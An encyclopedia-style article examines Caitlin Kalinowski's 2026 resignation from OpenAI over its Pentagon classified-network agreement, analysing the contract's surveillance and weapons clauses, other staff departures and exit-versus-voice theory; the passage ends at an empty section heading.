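# Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation and other principled departures from OpenAI

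## OpenAI's mission, its structure and the ways people leave

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work in its robotics division, resigned publicly on 7 March 2026 over how the company had announced its agreement to deploy AI models on the US Defense Department's classified networks. Other employees had already quit, citing the company's conduct, and at least one more has done so since. Many others, including several founders, have left for more ordinary reasons. Those who quit in protest often appeal to promises OpenAI made about its purpose and about who would control it.

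### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers committed $1 billion, but the lab expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years. The announcement named eleven founders and co-chairs: Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer, and seven engineers and scientists. Below, "cofounders" means these eleven people.

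*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that announcement on launch day, and in that copy OpenAI wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends at "possible". The edit is small and doesn't support much of a conclusion, but anyone quoting the founding text should use an old copy.

The cost of computing soon strained OpenAI's nonprofit structure. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. In March 2019 it therefore set up a "capped-profit" arm, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and everything above it went to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so an investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion.

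The nonprofit's board controlled the new arm. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. By then OpenAI had adopted the mission it still states, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's Charter, its statement of principles, came before their own financial stake. Staff who later accused the company of neglecting its mission could cite that agreement.

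OpenAI adopted its present structure on 28 October 2025 and describes it in *Our structure*. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company legally required to advance a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. Ordinary shares with no cap on returns replaced the capped ones. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

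The Foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI Group but controls it through special voting rights, which let it appoint every Group director and replace them at any time. The two boards have mostly the same members, so it is hard to picture one overruling the other. At the restructuring, every Foundation director also joined the Group's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. Kolter attends Group meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI promised to put a second director in that position within a year. In September 2026, the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI in 2021, would join its board and the safety committee on the same terms.

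Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, still considers the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but it judged the final terms much better than the original proposal. Those terms followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The campaign interprets them to mean that the Group's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders when they decide on safety and security, and that the Foundation can halt the release of a model.

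### The November 2023 board crisis

The nonprofit board had already used its authority once, with poor results, when it removed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. The remaining directors were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) said the board removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

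The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, writing to staff, "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). SiliconANGLE (2023), citing The Information, reported that three senior researchers followed him the same day. Most of the remaining staff then signed a letter threatening to leave. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle to bring Altman back under a new board (PBS, *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, 2023). Bret Taylor chaired it, Larry Summers joined, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to stay. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the three researchers had rejoined and that the company had not lost "a single employee".

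After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, the law firm WilmerHale attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown of trust between him and the board. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm ruled out product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances as causes, although some of the directors were known for their interest in AI safety. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board. Some caution is warranted because WilmerHale's client was a committee of the board that had replaced the one under review, and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Still, the directors' known interests are weak evidence of their motive, and the same is true of employees who leave.

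### Five ways of leaving

In a protest resignation, an employee leaves and publicly gives an objection to the employer's conduct as the reason. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned this way in October 2026, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

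Other people resign for private reasons, or give a mild reason without accusing anyone. Fidji Simo, the company's second-in-command, moved to a part-time advisory role in July 2026 because a chronic illness had worsened, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*. Others leave for a rival or a start-up. The cofounder John Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, in a shake-up that Fortune (2024) covered.

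In a dismissal, the company makes the decision. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had fired two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner. A reorganisation is less direct, as the company abolishes or shrinks a job and the person holding it leaves. Chris Malone, who ran OpenAI's data centres, left in August 2026 after the company had in effect split his job among three executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*.

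Some departures fit more than one category. Jan Leike co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in 2023 to work on controlling AI smarter than people and dissolved in May 2024. When he quit that month, his first public statement was "I resigned", which Fortune (2024) quoted the next day. That was too little for outsiders to classify his exit. Within days he published his objections to the company's priorities, which made it a protest resignation. He then joined Anthropic, so a count by destination would group him with Schulman. The stated reason is the better basis for classifying a departure, and the destination is secondary. Brockman's 2023 resignation also fits the definition of a protest resignation exactly, though he was objecting to Altman's removal rather than to a safety issue.

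### Why a count of departures can mislead

A list of departures is evidence of dissent only to the extent that the reasons are known. *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* (The Decoder, 2024) counted at least seven departures since the board crisis, but two of the seven people named had been fired. The number is a fair measure of lost expertise but too high as a measure of protest, and even the five resignations need checking one at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, could not speak to the reasons behind all the safety exits when Fortune (2024) interviewed him in August. Though well placed to guess, he could only suspect that the others shared his belief that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it.

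Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving after almost nine years, and wrote that there was no specific reason. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职* (2026), nevertheless presented him as a typical case of safety-minded people abandoning the company. OpenAI had dissolved his Mission Alignment team in February and, according to the article, moved him to a post with no power to review new products before launch. These changes make a grievance plausible, but Achiam did not express one.

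Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left in the same month. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that one executive would run both research and safety. PYMNTS called his exit a resignation in *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). A month later Axios, in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), grouped Heidecke and Achiam with departing sales and operations executives and relayed the view that the company was at last clearing out underperformers. Within about five weeks, Achiam's exit had been described as both a loss of conscience and the overdue removal of an underperformer, though neither description came from him.

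Most of that year's departures had little visible connection with safety, so adding them to the safety resignations would give a meaningless total. 凤凰网, in *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), counted at least 11 senior exits between April and July, including three leaders of the Stargate data-centre project who went to Meta. Kevin Weil, who ran the science division, and Bill Peebles, who led the video generator Sora, left in April as OpenAI cut exploratory projects to focus on products that earn money, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. Сизов (2026), in *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії*, attributed some of the year's exits to health and others to reorganisation. Hinchliffe (2026), in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*, reported that almost all of a group of senior women had left within two years of the company's hiring spree.

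Someone who objects to OpenAI's conduct may leave without saying so, and until May 2024 the company's exit contracts gave people a financial reason to stay quiet. A quiet exit is therefore weak evidence that someone was content, particularly before then.

Dismissals pose another problem, because the public mostly hears the employer's side. Before Robinson resigned, OpenAI had reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny, in *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), attributed that news to the Wall Street Journal and noted that TechCrunch's coverage of Robinson had reported no connection between the events. The dismissals and Robinson's resignation therefore belong under separate headings until someone shows a connection.

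Some people who leave OpenAI later return. Barret Zoph, a research executive who left in 2024, came back in January 2026 from Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Murati founded after she left, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

The table below classifies each exit by the reason the person gave in public, or by the company's action where the company made the decision. "Not established" means no reason is clear enough to classify the exit. The table is a selection, weighted towards safety staff and the most senior executives. The Next Web counted at least 12 senior executives who left in 2025, and none of them appears here.

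| Date | Name | Role | Type of exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 | Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research | Start-up (cofounded Anthropic) |
| Nov 2023 | Sam Altman | Chief executive, cofounder | Dismissal, reversed within days |
| Nov 2023 | Greg Brockman | President, cofounder | Protest resignation over Altman's removal, reversed within days |
| Early 2024 | William Saunders | Safety researcher | Protest resignation, explained publicly later |
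| Apr 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | Dismissal for alleged leaking |
| Apr 2024 | Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment researcher | Dismissal for alleged leaking |
| Apr 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Protest resignation |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, cofounder | Mild reason, then a start-up |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment | Protest resignation, then a rival (Anthropic) |
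| Aug 2024 | John Schulman | Researcher, cofounder | Rival (Anthropic) |
| Aug 2024 | Suchir Balaji | Researcher | Protest resignation over copyright, public in October |
| Sep 2024 | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Mild reason, then a start-up |
| Sep 2024 | Barret Zoph | Vice-president of research | Start-up; returned January 2026 |
| Oct 2024 | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on AGI readiness | Mild reason (wanted to work independently) |
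| Nov 2024 | Steven Adler | Safety researcher | No public reason at first; voiced alarm in January 2025 |
| Mar 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski | Hardware lead, robotics | Protest resignation |
| Apr 2026 | Kevin Weil | Head of OpenAI for Science | Reorganisation |
| Apr 2026 | Bill Peebles | Head of Sora | Reorganisation |
| Jul 2026 | Fidji Simo | Second-in-command | Private reason (illness); remains an adviser |
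| Jul 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist | Mild reason |
| Jul 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety | Disputed: reorganisation (Chen) or resignation (PYMNTS) |
| Aug 2026 | Brad Lightcap | Former chief operating officer | Start-up |
| Aug 2026 | Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | Not established |
| Aug 2026 | Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | Not established |
| Aug 2026 | Chris Malone | Head of data centres | Reorganisation |
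| Oct 2026 | David Robinson | Former transparency lead, safety team | Protest resignation |

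## Kalinowski's resignation and the Pentagon agreement

Kalinowski resigned eight days after OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and five days after Altman promised to tighten the contract. She objected mainly to the speed of the decision and accepted that AI has a role in national security. Some coverage made her complaint sound broader.

### From Anthropic's refusal to OpenAI's agreement

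OpenAI was a defence supplier before the dispute began. In June 2025 it won a one-year contract, worth up to $200 million, to give the Pentagon access to its models for work such as data analysis and cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The February 2026 agreement went further by covering classified systems. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for the Defense Department, OpenAI said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready.

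Anthropic, a rival lab, already had a contract for national security work and wanted guarantees that the military would not use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials replied that the department needed the flexibility to use commercial AI in all "lawful" operations (NPR, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, Michigan Public, 2026).

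Much of the argument was about who should set the limits. The Pentagon held that laws and regulations already governed its conduct and that a private company should not dictate further terms, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). Anthropic did not believe its limits would hold under the contracts the department had offered.

The talks failed on Friday 27 February. OpenAI secured its own contract hours after Anthropic refused to allow unconditional military use of Claude, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash* reported that the administration had blacklisted Anthropic and designated it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that could compromise military systems. Axios, however, reported that as of the night of Monday 2 March, the Pentagon had threatened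 the designation but had not sent a formal notice.

The timing made OpenAI look as if it had grabbed a contract that a competitor had lost by standing on principle. But Axios reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had already begun working on an alternative while the Anthropic talks were deteriorating. Altman said he shared Anthropic's worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had agreed to "technical safeguards" in both areas.

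On Saturday 28 February OpenAI published its reasons for the agreement and part of the contract. It said that the military needed strong AI models and that it had wanted to calm relations between the government and the AI labs. It had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and it opposed the threatened designation of Anthropic. It also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI was comparing its agreement with Anthropic's original contract, and it qualified the claim with "based on what we know". It said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach the same deal, so its account does not establish whether Anthropic turned down these terms or worse ones.

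### How "all lawful purposes" can coexist with red lines

OpenAI announced three red lines for its agreement with the Pentagon: no use of OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. But the contract allowed the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) called this language open to interpretation and softer than what Anthropic had demanded.

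The permission and the red lines are compatible because the contract's exclusions mostly follow existing law. The weapons clause, for example, barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it excluded nothing where no rule required human control. The contract also cited a 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which requires testing and appropriate human judgment but does not require a person to approve every strike. OpenAI's public red line on weapons was therefore considerably broader than the contract's clause.

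OpenAI also made an argument that did not depend on the law. It said it would supply the models only through the cloud and keep them off "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's onboard computer. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. The restriction is a real obstacle to using an OpenAI model to fly and fire a drone, but less of one to using a model in a data centre to rank targets for other systems to strike.

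Surveillance is a clearer example of the problem. Suppose a military analyst wants to know who attended a protest in Chicago. The department buys a month of phone location records from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. An OpenAI model picks out the phones that were near the protest, finds where each one spends the night, adds purchased browsing and financial records, and produces a list of names. This requires no intercepted calls or house searches, and US agencies have generally treated such purchases as lawful without a warrant. If they are right, the work could count as a lawful purpose.

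The first published wording might not have stopped this. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information" and required the handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and several intelligence laws and directives. But data on sale to anyone may not count as private information. Axios concluded that the wording would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs". The analyst could also argue that a search confined to one place and one month was not "unconstrained".

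OpenAI said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Both parties could sincerely hold that position and still disagree about whether the list of protesters counted as surveillance.

The company could also enforce a red line through its "safety stack", the filters and other technical controls around a model. OpenAI said it kept full discretion over these controls and that engineers with security clearances would be "in the loop". It could, in principle, block a lawful use. The published excerpt does not settle what would happen if the Pentagon insisted on such a use. OpenAI could argue that the permission is subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and the Pentagon could cite the words "all lawful purposes".

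OpenAI also claimed that later changes in the law could not weaken the contract, because it referred to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". The published text only weakly supports this. It gives a date for the weapons directive, but the clause on human control refers to law, regulation and department policy without dates. Lawyers routinely cite the surveillance statutes by their original years, 1947 and 1978, even though Congress has since amended them. The unpublished parts of the contract may contain a firmer rule.

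### The amendment of 2 March

Criticism grew over the weekend, and Altman tried to answer thousands of questions on X. He then approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract, according to Axios. On Monday 2 March he told employees in a memo that the company would amend it, and he posted the memo on X that night. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* described the memo as promising new language on spying.

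Altman conceded in the message that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He wrote that he had been trying to de-escalate but that the result "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The table compares the wording that OpenAI published on 28 February with what it added two days later.

| Subject | Wording published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and safety protocols | Nothing |
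| Surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with listed laws | No intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including with purchased personal data |
| Intelligence agencies | No exclusion of particular agencies | A Pentagon assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the services under this agreement |
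| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Nothing |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No taking over decisions that need human approval under the same rules | Nothing |
| Domestic policing | None, except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in law enforcement, and other law | Nothing |

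The new surveillance wording would probably stop the analyst in Chicago, because it explicitly covers commercially acquired data and the analyst is deliberately tracking Americans. It also drops the word "mass", so as written it protects individuals as well as large groups.

Several gaps remain. The ban covers "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so the department could argue that it does not apply to a project that targets foreigners but incidentally monitors Americans. In US surveillance law, a "U.S. person" is generally a citizen or permanent resident, so the term would exclude a foreign student at the same protest. The clause also opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that the law applies in addition to the ban, or that the ban covers only what the law already forbids. OpenAI presumably intends the first reading, which makes the ban stronger.

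The assurance about intelligence agencies is also less firm than it may look. OpenAI wrote that any services to them "would require a new agreement". Altman wrote in a post, which Townhall reproduced, that they would require "a follow-on modification to our contract", which sounds like an easier step.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about new ways AI might enable legal surveillance. He thought the update addressed this. He added that people's safety should not depend on their trust in AI companies or spy agencies, TechRadar reported. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

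When Axios reported on the amendment on 3 March, the parties had agreed on it but not formally signed it. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

### What Kalinowski objected to

Kalinowski announced her resignation on X and LinkedIn on Saturday 7 March. She wrote that "AI has an important role in national security", but that "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization" were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". Oreskovic (2026), in *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*, quoted her as saying that the decision was "about principle, not people" and that she had "deep respect for Sam and the team".

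In a follow-up post, Kalinowski clarified her complaint, writing that "the announcement was rushed without the guardrails defined", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal*. She called the issue "a governance concern first and foremost" and said such matters were too important to rush.

She did not accuse OpenAI of agreeing to spy on Americans or to build autonomous weapons, and she did not ask it to cancel the contract. Outlook Business nevertheless reported that she thought the deal had "crossed critical ethical lines". *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* (Goldman, 2026) fairly named the subjects that worried her in its headline but left out her point about process. She had stayed at OpenAI after the June 2025 Pentagon contract, which also suggests that she did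 not object to defence work as such.

Her objection was also substantive. She attached conditions to two uses of AI: judicial oversight for surveillance and human authorisation for lethal force. The amended contract met neither condition in those terms. It banned intentional domestic surveillance, which may be stricter than requiring a judge's approval, but left the weapons clause unchanged.

OpenAI responded to the substance of Kalinowski's criticism but not to her complaint about timing. A spokesperson said the agreement created "a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and summarised the red lines as "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". This summary was again broader than the contract, which limits only some uses of AI in autonomous weapons. The company acknowledged that people had "strong views" and promised further discussion with employees, governments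 and civil society.

Altman had already admitted in his message of 2 March that the company should not have rushed the announcement. The agreement needed an amendment within three days, which suggests that the guardrails were not finished. Altman presented the mistake mostly as one of communication, but Kalinowski considered it a failure in how the company made important decisions.

### Her role at OpenAI

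Early reports differed on how senior she was. ARY News ran a Reuters story under the headline *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon*. The Next Web (2026) called her OpenAI's most senior hardware executive and said she had joined to lead its robotics and consumer hardware division. Engadget's *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense* (2026) also called her "head of robotics" at first, but Engadget corrected this to "robotics hardware lead" on 8 March.

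In a 9 March statement, which The Decoder published, OpenAI said Kalinowski was responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division. She was not a researcher and did not lead robotics engineering. Aditya Ramesh ran the division, and Peter Welinder ran a separate one for consumer hardware.

The company's version closely matches what Goldman reported on the day she resigned, that she led "hardware and robotics operations teams", though the company had an obvious interest in making her sound less important. The larger title probably goes back to November 2024, when she announced that she was joining "to lead robotics and consumer hardware", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Names Meta Augmented Reality Vet Caitlin Kalinowski to Head Robotics Project* reported. She may have had a broader role at first, or the company may have divided the work differently as it grew. "Hardware and operations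 lead within robotics" best describes her role in March 2026.

Kalinowski was a prominent hire. She had been a technical lead on the MacBook Air and Mac Pro at Apple, and had run the hardware teams for Meta's virtual-reality headsets and Orion augmented-reality glasses. OpenAI told Engadget it had no plans to replace her. None of the descriptions of her job includes work on the Pentagon agreement, so her departure deprived OpenAI of hardware expertise but did not remove anyone from the military project.

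### What the dates rule out

Altman announced the amendment on 2 March and Kalinowski resigned on 7 March, so her resignation cannot have prompted the promise to amend the contract or the wording that OpenAI published with it. She may have raised her concerns inside the company before she left, which would have made her one of many critics that weekend, but her public statements do not describe her doing so. The amendment was still unsigned on 3 March, so her resignation could in theory have put pressure on the parties to finish it, but no account of the negotiations mentions this.

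Other pressures fit the dates better. OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts and moved to Claude, which rose to number one in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter by the time Townhall covered Altman's post.

According to a summary on daily.dev, ChatGPT uninstalls jumped 295%, but the figure comes without a baseline or time period, so it is little help in estimating how many people left for good.

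These pressures are hard to separate from the press coverage that fed them. The Decoder credited staff and users with getting OpenAI's attention. Altman said more generally that there had been "so much focus" on civil liberties that the company wanted to make the point especially clear. He wrote the message for employees before sharing it with the public, which suggests that unrest among staff mattered to him. The Pentagon had its own reasons to agree, since it was reassuring observers that it did not intend to spy on Americans. All of this happened before Kalinowski resigned.

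Her resignation kept the subject in the news for another weekend and prompted OpenAI to restate its red lines, though it added no new commitments.

### The principles of July 2026

Four months later, on 8 July, OpenAI published principles for national security and law enforcement work. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the drafting process and give his independent judgment. It also held company-wide listening sessions and involved staff from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. The principles apply to existing Pentagon work as well as future contracts.

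This looks a lot like the deliberation that Kalinowski had found missing, though it came after the agreement. Her resignation may have strengthened the case for consulting staff, but no public evidence establishes that it did. OpenAI's announcement does not mention her. It attributes the principles to advancing technology and to the company's growing work with the US and allied governments, especially in cyber defence and biosecurity. The backlash of early March is another plausible cause, and would have been even if she had stayed.

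On surveillance, the principles are broader than the amended contract in that they define domestic surveillance to include everyone within a government's jurisdiction, so the foreign student at the Chicago protest would count. They also rule out using AI to infer people's sensitive traits and then disadvantage them, to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to fabricate evidence. But they are looser in that they oppose "mass" surveillance and "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, the kind of qualifier that the March amendment had dropped. The principles do not replace the contract, so the Pentagon remains bound by the stricter wording where it applies.

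OpenAI's principles on weapons permit more than the slogan "no autonomous weapons" suggests. OpenAI opposes systems that choose and attack targets on their own, unless people have given suitable authorisation and set the system's operating limits. Under the principles, appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", so people may decide in advance what type of target a system can engage, where, and for how long. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed" but need heightened scrutiny, and the principles allow for offensive military operations.

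Kalinowski had objected to "lethal autonomy without human authorization". A commander can approve a type of target, an area and a time limit without authorising each strike. Her posts did not define authorisation, so it is unclear whether this would satisfy her. OpenAI maintains that its February restrictions are consistent with the July principles. This is more plausible for the contract's narrow weapons clause than for the unqualified red line against directing autonomous weapons.

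### Enforcement and the hiring of Dan Driscoll

In February, OpenAI said its cloud deployment would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines, partly by running classifiers, which are programs that flag prohibited uses. If the government broke the terms, the company could end the contract. In its July principles, however, the company acknowledged "highly sensitive environments where our visibility may appropriately be limited". The principles give government officials the main oversight role, supplemented by audit logs, misuse classifiers and other tools where the risk warrants it.

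In the principles, OpenAI also promises a set process for reviewing proposed uses. Past decisions will serve as precedents, which the company compares to case law. It promises to share them internally, subject to legal and security obligations, but not to publish them. Employees may therefore be able to check how OpenAI applies its rules, but outsiders mostly cannot.

Neither the agreement page nor the principles report a case in which OpenAI blocked a military use, found a breach or suspended a partner. This is only weak evidence of lax enforcement, because secrecy would hide most such cases. Without such reports, the public has little evidence apart from the company's word. TechRadar reported that Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, had warned in March that "layers of opacity" would severely hinder efforts to understand what military AI does in war.

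OpenAI's military ties have meanwhile grown. On 2 November 2026, it announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, who had stepped down as Army secretary two months earlier after reported clashes with Hegseth. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* that Driscoll, as "senior counselor for national security modernization", advises the company and its partners, with a focus on helping US allies use AI responsibly. The job also builds on Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defence programme, which it has opened to Ukraine and offered to American utilities.

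Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, saw the appointment as part of a trend of hiring senior officials to win government business and thought it could raise concerns about conflicts of interest (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). As Army secretary, Driscoll had promoted low-cost battlefield drones and pushed the military to buy commercial software rather than commission its own. OpenAI sells commercial software, so the concern is reasonable, though this is not evidence that he favoured the company while in office.

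The trend began well before the Pentagon agreement. Rogelberg traced it to June 2024, when OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director, to its board. Later that year the company partnered with the defence firm Anduril to work on drone threats. Kalinowski's resignation did not reverse the trend, but she had not asked OpenAI to reverse it. Her influence is better judged by whether OpenAI now settles its limits before it announces a sensitive deal. The July principles give it a procedure for this, but there is not yet public evidence of how well it works.

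### What Kalinowski did next

When she resigned, Kalinowski said she would take "a little time" but remained focused on "building responsible physical AI", meaning AI that acts through machines such as robots. In May 2026 she gave a long interview to a technology podcast. The accompanying page, *Why we're at the beginning of the AI hardware boom* from Lenny's Newsletter, described her as focused on robotics and did not name a new employer.

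She discussed her departure in the interview. According to the automatic summary in Recall's *How to ship hardware in the AI era* (2026), she again cited the speed and governance of the Pentagon announcement, and spoke of keeping to her personal boundaries and encouraging others to do the same. She also argued that the United States should invest in drones and build its own supply chains for military reasons. Another automatic summary, Video Highlight's *Why we’re at the beginning of the AI hardware boom*, says she chooses not to work for companies that make lethal technology but accepts that other people should. Automatic summaries can misstate what a speaker meant, but both agree with her posts from March that she set a limit for herself and did not oppose military technology in general.

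Her old division no longer exists as a separate team. In November 2026, OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into the main research organisation and its robotics hardware staff into the Applied organisation under Brockman, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). The company said its general-purpose models could control robots directly, so it no longer needed a separate team. It was also under pressure to cut costs. OpenAI still plans to build a humanoid robot, and Altman is aiming for a first public demonstration in 2027.

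## Three views of what public resignations achieve

Kalinowski resigned too late to have prompted OpenAI's promise to amend the Pentagon agreement, but that doesn't settle whether quitting in public is a good way to change a company. People who have studied that question, mostly with governments in mind, disagree. Some think a public resignation puts more pressure on an organisation than internal complaints can (the "pressure view" below). Others think it drains the organisation of the people most likely to reform it (the "drain view"). OpenAI's own statements fit a third view, that most exits are turnover or honest disagreement and that safety improves through the company's ordinary work (the "turnover view").

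### Exit and voice

All three views borrow from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how customers or members respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty keeps them from leaving at once, which gives voice time to work.

Economists had mostly trusted exit to correct bad service. When a bad shop loses customers, its owner notices and improves it. Hirschman had seen this fail on the Nigerian railways. Lorries competed with the trains even over long distances, so shippers could easily leave, yet the service stayed bad. He concluded that the shippers who minded most and would have complained most had switched to lorries, while the state covered the lost revenue. He expected the same to happen in public schools if the parents who cared most about quality moved their children to private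 ones.

Some managers may even welcome exit, because the workload shrinks and "the most troublesome individuals depart", as Levine writes in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*. He adds that managers can count the people leaving but cannot learn from the count why they left or what would have kept them. A protest resignation avoids this lack of information because it combines exit with voice.

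The threat of exit can also strengthen voice. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* uses game theory to describe this. In the model, leaders can change policy to prevent a damaging exit, and members who have a say in policy get a share of what both sides gain by avoiding it. Suppose that losing a researcher would cost a lab $5 million, and that the smallest policy change that would keep her would cost $2 million. Making that change saves the lab $3 million. If she has no say, the lab makes only that change and keeps the whole gain. If she can bargain, she may get a better policy. Once she has left, she and the lab have nothing to bargain over, though her exit may make the next researcher's threat more believable.

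George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, threatened to resign in the mid-1980s over the administration's plan to give lie detector tests to officials with access to highly classified information. He told reporters he would leave the day the government told him it did not trust him, and the White House quickly backed down, according to Brown University. He kept his job, so no list of resignations includes him. Such lists overrepresent threats that failed, and outsiders may never hear of private threats that worked.

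Hirschman treated one kind of exit separately, where a person can leave the organisation but not escape its effects. A researcher who quits OpenAI because she thinks its AI could endanger everyone is still in danger, so she has a reason to keep criticising the company from outside. She also has a reason to stay longer than a dissatisfied customer would, since she will bear part of the harm if her departure makes the company worse. Hirschman, writing in the nuclear age, even saw some use in officials too spineless to quit a dangerous government, because a few sensible people would still be inside when a crisis came.

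### What Weisband and Franck found

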